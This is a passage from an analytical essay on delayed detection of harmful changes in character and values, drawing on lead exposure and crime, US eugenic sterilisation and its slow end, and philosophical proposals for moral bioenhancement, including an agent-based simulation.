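| | Born after the local lead peak (Schwaba and colleagues) | Same comparison, with an average for each birth year (Fraas and colleagues) | 5 micrograms less lead per decilitre at age 11 (Reuben and colleagues) |
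|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.088 | +0.008 | +0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.217 | +0.002 | +0.14 |
| Neuroticism | −0.049 | −0.014 | −0.10 |

The Dunedin study seems to me the best evidence that lead changed character, because it measured each child's own exposure and the children were all born in the same year. But it covered only one town, tested each child's blood once, and found modest statistical support for each trait. It is also observational, so something unmeasured in the children's homes could have affected both their lead exposure and their personalities. A small real effect is more likely than not, but considerable doubt remains.

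Some signs appeared by age 11, when parents and teachers rated the children with more lead in their blood as more hyperactive and antisocial. In 1988, the Dunedin researchers reported that lead was linked to hyperactivity and inattention. But many 11-year-olds are restless, so nobody could have told from restlessness alone which children had lead in their blood.

### The dispute about crime

If lead made people more impulsive and aggressive, the effect may have shown up in crime rates, which are far more conspicuous than questionnaire results. American crime rose from about 1960 to 1990 and then fell steeply, surprising experts who had predicted a further rise. Several researchers noticed that crime had followed a similar curve to children's lead exposure about 20 years earlier. That delay would make sense, because people commit most crimes as young adults.

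Hall reviews the evidence on lead and crime. Rick Nevin found that crime in the United States and eight other countries started to fall about 19 years after lead began to leave petrol. Jessica Reyes compared American states and found that violent crime fell most where lead had fallen most. Her model implied that the decline in lead should have cut violent crime by 56%, more than the actual fall of 34%. She found no link with property crime, whereas Nevin did. Two other researchers compared murder rates across 11 birth cohorts and found no link with lead, although 11 cohorts are too few for a powerful test.

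Studies that follow individuals find a much weaker link between lead and crime. In a group of about 1,000 people born in Christchurch, New Zealand, childhood lead exposure explained less than 1% of the differences in offending, while the studies of whole populations attributed between 56% and 90% of the variation in crime rates to lead. *The association between lead exposure and crime*, a systematic review, lists mixed results for individuals. In a Chicago study of 212 people, for instance, those with more childhood lead exposure showed somewhat more antisocial behaviour but no clear increase in arrests.

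Hall regards the gap between the two kinds of study as the main anomaly in the evidence, and concludes that lead probably played only a small part. But the gap is weaker evidence against lead than it looks, because a cause can explain almost nothing about why one person offends and another doesn't, and still matter a lot when it changes for everybody. Suppose that the tendency to offend follows a bell curve, that the top 5% of people commit crimes, and that lead explains only 0.64% of the variation in that tendency (a correlation of 0.08). If everyone's lead then falls by two standard deviations, everyone's tendency to offend falls by 0.16 standard deviations. This reduces the share of people above the threshold from 5% to about 3.6%, a fall of more than a quarter.

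The calculation shows only that a large effect is possible. It is hard to establish whether it happened, because so much else changed for the same people. The Supreme Court legalised abortion across the United States in 1973, the year the EPA issued its first limits on lead. Some economists attribute the fall in crime to abortion, arguing that fewer unwanted children grew up to offend. Under either explanation, the improvement should begin with children born in the mid-1970s and reach the crime figures in the early 1990s.

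### Why slow spread did not help

According to the argument from slowness, conditions for noticing a change were good. In 1973 nearly everyone over 50 had been born before leaded petrol went on sale. In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, people over 50 would make up 48% of adults. They would also have held most of the senior posts in government and medicine. Many had been exposed to lead from paint as children, but not from petrol. Yet epidemiologists made the connection between lead and children's behaviour using blood samples, and older people's impressions of the young played no evident part.

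One reason is that the effect was small. With a correlation of 0.08, if you picked two people from the Dunedin study at random, the one with more childhood lead would be the more neurotic about 53 times in 100. No parent or employer could see a difference that small. A shift of half a standard deviation across the population might have attracted attention, so the case is mainly evidence about small changes. Small changes can still do a lot of harm when they affect hundreds of millions of people.

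Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because everyone noticed the rise in crime, and governments spent heavily on fighting it. If lead contributed to the rise, people saw the harm and for decades blamed other things. An older person who thought the young were wilder than they used to be could blame television, divorce, drugs or city life, and older people have complained about the young in many periods when there was no new poison in the air. Harm that takes 20 years to appear is hard to separate from all the other differences between one generation and the next.

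A slower spread would probably have made the change in character even harder to notice. If all petrol had become leaded on one day in 1925, anyone who later compared people born in 1920 with people born in 1930 might have found a sudden difference. Instead, exposure rose over half a century, alongside car ownership and the growth of suburbs, so its effects would have looked like one more gradual trend. The United States removed lead from petrol more abruptly, and Schwaba and colleagues, like Reyes, relied on that removal to look for lead's effects.

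Uneven exposure and blood tests both helped researchers more than slowness did. Uneven exposure let them compare counties, states and individual children at the same date. Such comparisons are useful only if differences in exposure don't coincide with other differences, such as poverty, and luckily they didn't in Dunedin. Blood tests measure a child's exposure independently of how the child behaves, so researchers could compare classmates who had lived through the same events. Without these tests, it would also have been much harder to refute the industry's claim that the lead came mainly from paint.

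Even with blood tests, researchers had almost no unexposed people to use as a comparison. Every child tested in Dunedin had at least 4 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and 94% had more than 5, the level at which American health authorities recommended attention in 2019, when Reuben and colleagues published their results. The researchers could compare children with more and less lead, but they could not tell what the whole group would have been like with none.

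### Why governments removed the lead

American regulators acted for other reasons. In 1973 the EPA said its purpose was to protect public health, and pointed to the over-exposure of children in cities. It also required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for new cars, because lead ruins their catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases. When the agency tightened the limit on lead in 1985, it again cited health, especially children's. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) described the tighter limit as the agency's greatest single step against lead in petrol, and the agency expected it to spare 172,000 children from harmful effects in 1986 alone.

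The economic case also rested on children's health. *Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes* reports that the original cost-benefit analysis counted the effects of early exposure on later earnings. Fraas and colleagues note that the agency still bases its rules for lead on cognitive function, mainly IQ. From the 1970s on, the medical evidence included disturbed behaviour in children but not adult personality. Reyes notes that the law behind the phase-out was never intended to affect crime.

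So lead was removed from petrol before anyone had recognised its effect on character. When Schwaba and colleagues published their results, the American ban was already 25 years old. If lead had affected only character, and had not also poisoned refinery workers, lowered test scores and ruined catalytic converters, it is hard to see what would have prompted anyone to remove it. Without that removal, Schwaba and colleagues could not have made their before-and-after comparison.

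The ban also did nothing for people who had already grown up. If the effects last for life, as the Dunedin results up to age 38 suggest they might, an American born in 1975 who lives to 80 will have them until about 2055, more than 130 years after the mistake began in 1922.

### Temperament and values

One objection is that lead damaged people's health and temperament but did not change their values. None of these studies measured what people believed was right. A less conscientious person may believe just as firmly in keeping promises but keep fewer of them.

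The objection is partly right, since lead clearly changed people's dispositions and it is doubtful whether it changed their values. But agreeableness includes compassion and respect for others, and someone who feels less compassion will probably give other people's suffering less weight when it conflicts with what they want. That is close to a change in what they treat as important, even if they would answer a survey about morality as they did before.

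The problem of tracing a delayed effect to its cause carries over best from leaded petrol to changes of values, because it doesn't depend on whether the effect is on temperament or on values. Other features carry over less well. People announce their values and argue about them, so a new belief is easier to notice than a slight loss of patience. But a change of values usually wins sincere supporters who say it is an improvement, whereas nobody argued for being less conscientious. The petrol industry defended its product by denying the harm, and once people accepted the evidence, they agreed that the harm was bad. A change of values also gives no warning comparable to the convulsions of refinery workers.

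## Eugenic sterilisation in the United States: a moral error corrected over two generations

From 1907 until the 1970s, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people whom officials had judged unfit to have children. Most were patients in state institutions for the mentally ill or the intellectually disabled. The policy was part of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Unlike the petrol industry, supporters of sterilisation said openly what they were doing and thought it was right, so the practice could not end until someone changed their minds or replaced them.

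More Americans came to accept that the state may take away someone's ability to have children for the good of society. The belief was respectable at the time. Over 300 American colleges, including Harvard and Berkeley, taught eugenics, according to The New Republic's *Sterilization's Cruel Inheritance*. *Vasectomy and Eugenics* (1911), a medical editorial, argued that nobody has an inalienable right even to life, and that society should insist on sterilising "feeble-minded" people, though not the insane or habitual criminals.

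### How the laws spread

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913) lists Washington, California and Connecticut as following in 1909. Twelve states had laws by 1914, according to the legal historian Paul Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws*, but sterilisation didn't become widely popular until the late 1920s. The laws therefore didn't spread through younger generations replacing older ones. A legislature can change a state's law quickly, and several did so before most of their voters agreed.

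Courts, governors, voters and nervous doctors slowed the spread of sterilisation. Wellerstein (2011), in *States of Eugenics*, reports that 15 states had passed laws by early 1921, but courts had struck down five of them and one state had repealed its own. In five other states, governors vetoed the laws or voters revoked them. Doctors in many hospitals didn't dare to operate because patients could sue them if a court overturned the law. Only California sterilised many people, performing almost 80% of the 3,233 operations reported nationwide.

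Harry Laughlin, a eugenics campaigner, had written a model law to get round these difficulties, and Virginia adopted a version in 1924. Supporters wanted the Supreme Court to uphold it, because that would override the state courts that had ruled against sterilisation, as Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era* explains. For a test case, they chose Carrie Buck, a teenager in a Virginia institution where her mother was also a patient. Officials said Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded.

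In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a country that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He also praised the law's safeguards, which included notice, a hearing and two possible appeals.

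The safeguards failed because the people running them all wanted the same result. Lombardo reports that Buck's own lawyer conspired with the institution's lawyer to have the law upheld. The diagnosis was false, and she had become pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Holmes relied on the Virginia courts' account, which nobody in the case had seriously challenged.

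The ruling removed much of the legal risk in every state at once. Adam Cohen, who wrote a history of the case, reports 322 operations in institutions in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 combined, so the annual rate more than tripled. Kentucky's legislature still rejected a sterilisation bill after the ruling. Georgia passed the last new state law in 1937, 30 years after Indiana passed the first.

### How many people the states sterilised

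The most complete national count, which Wellerstein uses, gives 63,643 operations by 1964. California performed 20,108 of these, Virginia 7,162 and North Carolina 6,297. Wellerstein thinks the order of magnitude is right but the exact figure is misleadingly precise, because hospitals probably left many operations unreported. Much of the data came from organisations that favoured sterilisation, such as the Human Betterment Association, whose surveys appear in the University of Vermont's *Data Sources on Eugenic Sterilizations*.

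The final total was probably somewhat higher, because several states continued sterilising people after 1964. Lombardo gives about 8,300 for Virginia. Reason's *Compulsory Sterilization, State by State* cites an estimate of more than 7,600 for North Carolina from 1929 to 1973. Those two figures alone would add about 2,400 to the national count, although better records may explain part of the difference. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts the total at almost 70,000. Sources also differ on the number of states, from 31 to 33.

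Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A historical perspective on eugenics* says the total had reached 60,000 by the Second World War. That date is probably too early, because it would leave fewer than 4,000 operations for the next two decades, and the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, reports that the numbers rose in some states during the 1950s and 1960s.

### How sterilisation ended

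In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a sterilisation law for the first time. Oklahoma wanted to sterilise Jack Skinner, who had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. Justice William Douglas wrote that "there is no redemption for the individual whom the law touches". But the Court overturned the law because it exempted embezzlers, who had committed much the same offence as thieves. The justices expressly declined to reconsider how far a state's power to sterilise extended, and *Buck v. Bell* still stood.

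The largest programme, California's, collapsed nine years later for reasons that had little to do with either ruling. Sterilisations there fell by 80% between 1951 and 1952, and by 1960 there were fewer than six a year. Wellerstein traces the fall to changes in hospital management. Fred Butler, who had run the Sonoma State Home since 1918, retired in 1949, when his hospital was performing 53% of the state's sterilisations. That year Governor Earl Warren appointed Frank Tallman to run the state's mental hospitals. Tallman wanted to bring the hospital superintendents under central control, and his department began to demand far more evidence of consent and need before approving an operation.

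Tallman regarded the old practice as out of date, but nothing suggests that it disturbed him morally. Wellerstein found nobody who claimed credit for ending sterilisation in California or who seems to have noticed that it had ended. The horror people now feel became widespread only in the 1970s, along with ideas about patients' autonomy and women's rights. As with lead, most of the correction came before most people recognised the mistake.

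California kept its sterilisation law until 1979. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The 32 States That Used to Sterilize Their Citizens* (2021) dates most states' repeals to the 1960s and 1970s. Virginia's governor apologised in 2002 and California's in 2003. In 2013 North Carolina became the first state to set up a compensation fund for surviving victims, 84 years after its programme began.

The intervals depend on which criticism we count as the first serious one. A papal encyclical condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and a committee of the American Neurological Association published a critical report in 1936. The table uses those dates and California's record.

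| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First state law, 1907 | Last new state law, 1937 | 30 |
| Papal condemnation, 1930 | Collapse of California's programme, 1952 | 22 |
| Neurologists' report, 1936 | Collapse of California's programme, 1952 | 16 |
| Collapse of California's programme, 1952 | Repeal in California, 1979 | 27 |
| Repeal in California, 1979 | Governor's apology, 2003 | 24 |

California changed early, so the table makes the country as a whole seem to have changed sooner than it did. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage boy who learned around 1973 that his institution had scheduled him for sterilisation. He objected violently because he wanted children, then gave up when he saw that he could do little to stop it.

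The harm latency was close to zero, since victims who understood the operation knew at once what they had lost. The detection delay was still more than 60 years, if we date general recognition to the 1970s, because legislators and judges knew about the loss all along but didn't consider it a sufficient objection. With lead, by contrast, few people could see the harm, though anyone who did would have objected to it.

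### Slow spread and uneven spread

A change spreads slowly if it takes a long time to reach most of a population, and unevenly if it reaches some places or groups before others. Suppose a new attitude has reached half of a country's people after 20 years. They could be half the people in every state, or everyone in half of the states. The spread is equally slow in both cases, but only in the second are there whole legislatures, courts and hospitals it hasn't reached.

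Uneven spread can be useful even when the change is fast. If one state adopts a policy overnight and its neighbour never does, people can compare the two the next year. Slow but even spread is less useful, as leaded petrol showed. Hanson's argument that cultures correct their norms through variety and selection is also mainly about unevenness.

Sterilisation varied by state and by hospital. About 15 of the 48 states never passed a sterilisation law. In California, superintendents could sterilise patients but didn't have to, and by 1950 Sonoma had sterilised 5,530 people while Agnews, a hospital with considerably more patients, had sterilised 799. Leonard Stocking, who ran Agnews until 1931, probably spared hundreds of people the operation because he thought heredity had little to do with mental illness and preferred treatments such as electrical stimulation and ultraviolet light. Wellerstein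 sees no sign that he cared especially about patients' rights.

### Who noticed, and why they could

Catholics were the most persistent opponents. They had formed their views on marriage and the body long before eugenics existed, so they judged it by values it had not shaped. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in Buck's case, was a Catholic, but he gave no reasons, so we can't be sure that his religion explains his vote. Tallman told Warren in 1951 that his department had drafted California's new law so as not to offend the Church. Catholic opposition could survive even a fast spread of eugenics, provided that a large community kept its earlier values and was free to say what it thought.

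Some critics abroad objected even earlier. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), an editorial that appears to be British, accepted that insanity and feeble-mindedness were hereditary but still called sterilisation a drastic step that would take away a natural right. A bill to allow sterilisation failed in the British Parliament in 1931, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. However quickly sterilisation spread through the American states, observers like these could judge the laws from outside because other countries hadn't adopted the practice.

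Geneticists could see part of the problem without waiting for any effects. Take a condition that appears only in people who inherit a gene variant from both parents, and suppose that it affects one person in 100. If people choose partners without regard to the variant, it makes up a fraction *q* = 0.1 of all copies of the gene. If a country then sterilises every affected person before they have children, the fraction after *n* generations is

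*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

and the share of people affected is the square of this. It takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to get from one person in 100 to one in 1,000. Progress is slow because 90% of the copies are in healthy carriers, whom nobody sterilises. Reginald Punnett, a British geneticist, published calculations of this kind in 1917.

Supporters answered that the share of people affected would fall from 1% to about 0.83% in the first generation, and that this might be worth having. But the calculation assumes that a single gene causes the condition. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes this as untenable for most forms of mental illness and intellectual disability, so the real benefit would have been much less predictable.

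Refuting the science had little effect because many of the people in charge had other reasons for sterilising people. Fred Butler said in 1930 that his hospital practically disregarded whether a patient's condition was hereditary, because he thought a feeble-minded mother could rarely look after children properly. Fred Clark, the superintendent at Stockton, believed that vasectomies improved men's mental health. From the late 1930s, supporters also described sterilisation as a way to protect vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy.

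In Skinner's case, Chief Justice Harlan Stone cited the neurologists' report when he wrote that no investigation had shown criminal tendencies to be generally inheritable. But he accepted that some mental deficiency was inheritable and that a state could act on it after a proper hearing. The critics depended on the freedom to publish, and the slow spread of eugenic ideas gave them more time to build their argument, but the ruling covered criminals, not the hospital patients who made up most of the victims.

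The victims were the first to notice the mistake, but had the least power to correct it. California's law had no appeals mechanism until 1951, and the only case there that challenged an operation ordered against a guardian's wishes was dismissed on a technicality. Skinner succeeded where Buck had failed partly because his lawyers were trying to win. Victims needed an independent lawyer and a court willing to listen, and the slow spread of eugenic values did not provide either.

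States without sterilisation laws did less to correct the error than one might expect. Comparing California with Ohio, which had no such law, would not have shown in 1940 whether the policy worked, because eugenicists promised benefits that would take generations to appear. Tallman had run Ohio's mental hospitals before he moved to California, and his experience of working without a sterilisation law may have made him quicker to see the operation as unnecessary, although changing medical opinion could have had the same effect on someone from anywhere.

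The example of Nazi Germany probably mattered more in the 1970s, when people already had other reasons to object to sterilisation, than it had earlier. 24/7 Wall St. says that the shock of Nazi Germany helped end popular support, but Wellerstein found no comparisons with Germany when California's programme collapsed. Kaelber, in *Eugenics*, points out that the *New York Times* had reported on the Nazi programme in detail before it began in 1934, and that some American states kept sterilising people long after the war.

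### How much slowness helped

The best argument for slowness starts from the fact that the states sterilised far fewer people than they might have. Delaware's rate peaked in the 1930s at about 18 sterilisations a year per 100,000 residents, by Kaelber's calculation. At that rate, the whole country, with about 130 million people at the end of the decade, would have sterilised about 23,400 people a year and passed its actual total in under three years. Germany's peak rate was 75 to 80 per 100,000, which in the United States would have meant about 100,000 people a year.

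Germany also shows what could happen when the same view spread quickly and evenly. Its law applied to the general population, and doctors risked a fine if they didn't report candidates to central sterilisation courts. By Wellerstein's figures, the regime sterilised over 400,000 people, most of them in the first four years, while American states sterilised less than a sixth as many in six decades. Kaelber and Lombardo put the German total nearer 350,000. Because adoption was never complete in the United States, opponents survived in churches, courts, universities and whole states, and some officials knew how to run a hospital without sterilising anyone.

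Most of this argument is about uneven spread and dissent rather than speed. State judges struck down laws, governors vetoed them, and superintendents such as Stocking ignored them. They could have done so even if the change had taken less than 30 years. The comparison with Germany is also poor evidence about the effect of speed alone, because the Nazis suppressed their critics while imposing the law.

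The argument against relying on slow change is that the extra time did little good in this case. By early 1921, five state courts had already ruled against sterilisation, and the states had reported 3,233 operations. About 95% of the operations recorded by 1964 therefore took place after judges had publicly explained what was wrong with the laws. Early corrections can also be undone if supporters of the change keep trying. A court struck down Indiana's law in 1921, and the state passed a new one in 1927.

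The practice also became ordinary over time. People who might have been appalled by thousands of operations in one year had four decades to get used to hundreds a year. By the 1940s, California's superintendents requested sterilisations on a standard form with checkboxes for the patient's condition, and the state could approve a request on the day it arrived. When the legislature rewrote the law in 1951, the *Sacramento Bee* reported the change in one line of its smallest type.

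The correction depended partly on officials growing old. Butler told an interviewer in 1970 that he still held his old premise about who should have children, "whether I am right or whether I am wrong". This fits the panel studies, in which most adults keep their dispositions. Because a few people held the authority in California, one retirement made a large difference, and the change didn't have to wait for a whole generation to die. But by the time Butler retired, he had been in the post for more than 30 years and his hospital had sterilised over 5,500 people, a harm that no repeal or apology could undo.

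### What one case can support

This history is a counterexample to the idea that slow spread reliably leads people to correct a moral mistake before it does great harm. We can't tell from it how much longer sterilisation would have lasted if every state had adopted it in 1907. The sudden change might have provoked a national outcry, or opponents might have lost the courts and hospitals from which they resisted.

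Comparisons with other countries give only weak evidence about whether local variation affected how quickly sterilisation stopped. Sweden, a free country, had a single national law from 1935 to 1975 that allowed sterilisation without consent, and it took about as long to stop as the slower American states. That counts somewhat against the importance of variation. But California, where hospitals differed enormously, had nearly stopped by 1952, and Britain never started. These countries also differed in religion, welfare policy and the power of their doctors, any of which might explain the dates.

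Historians write about eugenic sterilisation as a moral error because later generations came to see it as one. If another mistaken value had spread just as slowly and people had got used to it, it would now count as common sense, and historians would not record it as an error. The recorded cases therefore probably make slow correction look more dependable than it is.

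## Moral enhancement by drugs or inherited genes: how fast it would spread

Lead exposure may have changed people's characters by accident, and eugenicists tried to change a population by deciding who could have children. Since 2008, some philosophers have proposed changing moral character deliberately. Moral enhancement is any attempt to improve people's moral dispositions, including ordinary upbringing. Moral bioenhancement, the controversial version, would use drugs, embryo selection, or edits to genes that children inherit. Nobody can do this reliably yet. Its best-known supporters want it because they think ordinary moral improvement is dangerously slow, though other people might see that slowness as a protection.

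### The argument from urgency

*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2013) starts from the claim that human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. As a result, according to *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, people care much more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers. Technology has meanwhile multiplied the damage people can do. Around the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy life on Earth by means such as biological weapons.

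They also argue that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. This is because a life depends on many conditions at once, and removing any one of them ends it. If that is right, a large majority of decent people cannot simply cancel out the harm done by a few malicious ones, and a huge population is bound to contain a few.

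The last step in Persson and Savulescu's argument is that education works too slowly. They think people have improved very little morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has come. They suggest this is because people must not only know what is good but also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and xenophobia. They conclude that humanity urgently needs to "speed up the pace of moral improvement", mainly by strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They wrote in 2008, in a passage reproduced in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that biomedical means might work more thoroughly and more quickly than traditional ones.

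The claim about education is open to doubt. Harris (2010) pointed out in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that education, public disapproval and legislation had greatly reduced racism within a hundred years. Persson and Savulescu replied that anti-racism is often a façade, and that xenophobia can flare up again, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Some attitudes can change much faster than a comparison with Socrates suggests, as American opinion on same-sex marriage did. But polls measure what people approve of, and Persson and Savulescu worry about what people do under pressure. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think human morality is flexible enough for traditional methods to work, and cite the abolition of slavery, though abolition took generations and, in the United States, a civil war.

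How many people would need the treatment depends on the threat. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* separates dangers that people create on purpose, such as biological weapons, from those that persist because people don't make the effort to change, such as climate change. Making half the population more considerate would help with the second kind but much less with the first, because one malicious person outside the programme might be enough to carry out an attack. Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. They are therefore asking for a fast, universal change, and if it were a mistake, it could reach everyone before anybody noticed.

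### What the critics say about pace and error

Harris thinks that cognitive enhancement, meaning anything that improves people's thinking in general, could save lives by speeding up science. He took Persson and Savulescu to want it put on hold until moral enhancement was ready. They replied that they wanted both kinds of enhancement, because finding a moral treatment depends on scientific progress.

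Harris also expected a long wait before moral bioenhancement became possible, perhaps a longer one before it became universal, and a still longer one before anyone knew whether it worked. If he is right, a mistake would take longer to notice than the enhancement would take to spread. Harris was making a different point, that people would go on dying of preventable causes in the meantime.

The last wait would be long even if the treatment worked as intended, because success would mean avoiding catastrophes. Suppose the risk of a global catastrophe is 1% a year and the treatment halves it. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years is then about 78% with the treatment and 61% without it, so 50 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the treatment had worked. Side effects, such as people becoming too trusting, might show up much sooner.

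Agar (2014), in *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe*, expects biomedical methods to strengthen some capacities that contribute to moral judgment but not others. A drug might increase sympathy, for example, without improving the sense of fairness. He thinks moral bioenhancement would probably worsen the threats from climate change and weapons of mass destruction. A reply, *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, reasonably argues that someone can be unusually strong in one moral capacity without judging worse overall. Even so, lopsided judgment probably does more damage when everybody has taken the same drug and leans the same way than in a mixed population, where some people are too soft-hearted and others too strict.

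*Better Living Through Chemistry?* (Sparrow, 2013) compares treatment with teaching. A teacher who wants to change a pupil's values has to be ready to give reasons, and the pupil may reply with better ones and change the teacher's mind. Someone who alters the pupil's brain directly doesn't have to listen to a reply. Sparrow worries about freedom, because the people who give the treatment have power over those who receive it. But the difference also affects how mistakes are noticed, since teachers can hear objections while they teach, whereas doctors would have to wait for effects on behaviour. Sparrow acknowledges that small children can't argue back. When they are older, they can argue and reject what their parents taught them, but they can't give up the genes their parents chose.

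In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Sparrow argues that a programme for a whole society would commit the state to moral perfectionism, the promotion of one ideal of how people should be. Any mistake in that ideal would affect everyone. He also suspects that a government able to change people's motives would find it easier to make them docile than good.

*Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* suggests a compromise: using drugs that improve attention and reduce fatigue to help people learn faster during ordinary moral education. Pupils could still argue with their teachers, which meets part of Sparrow's objection. But the drugs would also help people learn mistaken values faster.

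### A simulation of people choosing their values

In *Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated a society whose members can choose their own social preferences, as people might if suitable drugs existed. Each simulated person, or agent, has a social value orientation, which is how much they care about their own benefit and other people's. Individualists care only about their own benefit, altruists only about other people's, and prosocial agents about both equally. Competitors want to do well and want others to do badly.

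Each game gives a benefit *S* to the agent and a benefit *O* to the other player. The agent's satisfaction with the result is

satisfaction = *S*(*w*·α) + *O*(*w*·β)

where *w* lists how strongly the agent holds each orientation, α lists how much each orientation values one's own benefit, and β how much it values the other player's. If *S* is 4 and *O* is 2, a pure individualist gets a satisfaction of 4, a pure altruist 2 and a purely prosocial agent 3. The simulation also adds up the benefits each agent receives, whether or not the agent values them. Sandberg and Fabiano call this total vitality.

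The standard simulation had 100 agents and ran for 5,000 rounds. In each round every agent played ten games with randomly chosen partners. Agents then compared their results with those of others and moved towards someone more successful:

*w*(new) = (1 − *r*) *w*(old) + *r* *w*(other)

The copying rate *r* sets how far an agent moves toward the person it copies. At *r* = 0.1, an agent has to copy the same person about seven times to close half the gap, and at *r* = 0.5 once is enough. An orientation also had a 1% chance of changing at random, because people sometimes try something quite different. In some versions, the simulation removed agents with very low vitality, usually the bottom 5%, and replaced them with typical humans or copies of other agents.

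Without removals, agents who started with random orientations and played random games ended up in one of two stable states. The population became either prosocial or sadomasochistic, meaning that agents preferred bad outcomes for themselves and for everyone else. Both states are stable because everyone in them wants the same thing. Two prosocial agents can both be satisfied with the outcome that is best for them jointly, and two sadomasochists with the worst, but two competitors can't both be satisfied because each wants the other to lose. Removing the bottom 5% almost always broke up the sadomasochistic state and left only the prosocial one.

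Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic threshold is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%, because death rates in most developed countries are fairly low even among the poorest. In their model, a threshold near 1% produced a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents, even when everyone started with typical human orientations. At realistic thresholds, they expect no single stable outcome unless the available drugs can change only how prosocial or individualistic people are.

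The simulation also suggests that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their values have changed for the worse. The sadomasochists, for example, were highly satisfied. Some runs used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In these runs, satisfaction sometimes fell as the population became more cooperative, because agents who had adapted to an uncooperative society disliked the change even though they gained from it. Vitality was a better measure because it didn't depend on what the agents had come to value.

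In the same runs, behaviour could change suddenly even though values changed slowly. Agents' orientations drifted for a long time with little visible effect, and then the whole population started to cooperate once there were enough credible cooperators. If real populations behave like this, a slow change of values might give little warning, because people's behaviour would look normal until the change was well advanced.

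Faster copying reduced variety but did not change which orientations won. At high copying rates a few orientations dominated, and the population moved from one to another in steps. Uniform populations can cooperate very reliably, but they are vulnerable to uncooperative outsiders because no subgroup resists the outsiders. A uniformly uncooperative population has nobody who could restart cooperation. Sandberg and Fabiano warn that moral "monocultures may have the same ecological problems as biological monocultures", such as a field of identical plants that a single disease can wipe out.

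They expect drugs and genes to affect variety differently. Someone who gives up a drug becomes a typical human again, so the population keeps some people with the old dispositions. Genetic methods might produce a more varied population, but people can differ from one another without any of them having the old dispositions, so this variety would not necessarily provide unchanged observers.

The simulation is too simple to forecast anything. Its agents know each other's preferences exactly, have no memory of past games and no reputations, and don't form groups. Leaving out groups is a serious omission, because groups whose members cooperate most with each other tend to cooperate least with outsiders. A drug that made people more loyal to their own side could therefore make wars more likely. Sandberg and Fabiano acknowledge all of this. The simulation also can't show how many years a change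 would take, because a round doesn't stand for any particular length of time. And agents see the results of an orientation at once and can change again in the next round, which roughly describes a drug with quick effects but not a gene.

### Drugs

As of 2026, doctors have no drug that reliably makes people more moral. Sandberg and Fabiano cite experiments in which people with depleted serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, were more likely to keep overusing a shared resource, and others that linked the hormone oxytocin to trust and generosity. The oxytocin results now look weaker, because Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the best-known trust experiment with a larger group in 2020 and found no overall effect. Some philosophers are interested in psychedelics, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments, not evidence that the drugs work.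 Sparrow notes that ecstasy already encourages compassion but would make people act worse in many situations that call for principle or concern about distant strangers.

If a suitable drug existed, it could spread within years. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox reached every country between 1967 and 1977, and Covid vaccines reached more than half of the world's population in about a year. Governments backed both campaigns, and the vaccines protected the people who took them. A voluntary moral drug would probably spread more slowly, because people are less willing to enhance traits they regard as fundamental, such as kindness and empathy, according to research that Sandberg and Fabiano cite.

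A drug also gives researchers unusually good ways to notice a mistake. They can test it against a placebo, which gives them a comparison group from the start. They can also ask people to stop taking it for a month and judge their own behaviour while they are off it. People who have stopped may keep habits they formed on the drug, but they are much closer to unchanged observers than people who are still taking it. These methods work best for effects that appear quickly. If the drug slowly weakened people's willingness to confront wrongdoing, a six-month trial could easily miss it.

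A mistake made with a drug can be corrected quickly, because most drugs leave the body within days or weeks. In this respect, drugs are the most similar of the three routes to a model update. There are exceptions, especially in children, whose brains are still developing and who may keep some effects for life. More generally, people have to want to stop taking the drug, and if it has changed their values, they may see no reason to. Regulators and doctors may not see a reason either if they take it too.

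### Embryo selection and heritable edits

In embryo selection, a clinic tests the genes of a couple's IVF embryos and transfers the one with the best predicted result. Clinics can already rank embryos by their estimated risk of some diseases, and some American companies offer predictions of intelligence. There is much less evidence for predicting moral dispositions. Sandberg and Fabiano mention common variants of the oxytocin receptor gene that seem to explain some of the variation in how prosocial people are, but this is far from enough for a useful test.

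The likely size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose a genetic score predicts a fraction *R*² of the variation in a trait. Only about half of that variation occurs between siblings, so the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

gain = *i* × √(*R*² / 2)

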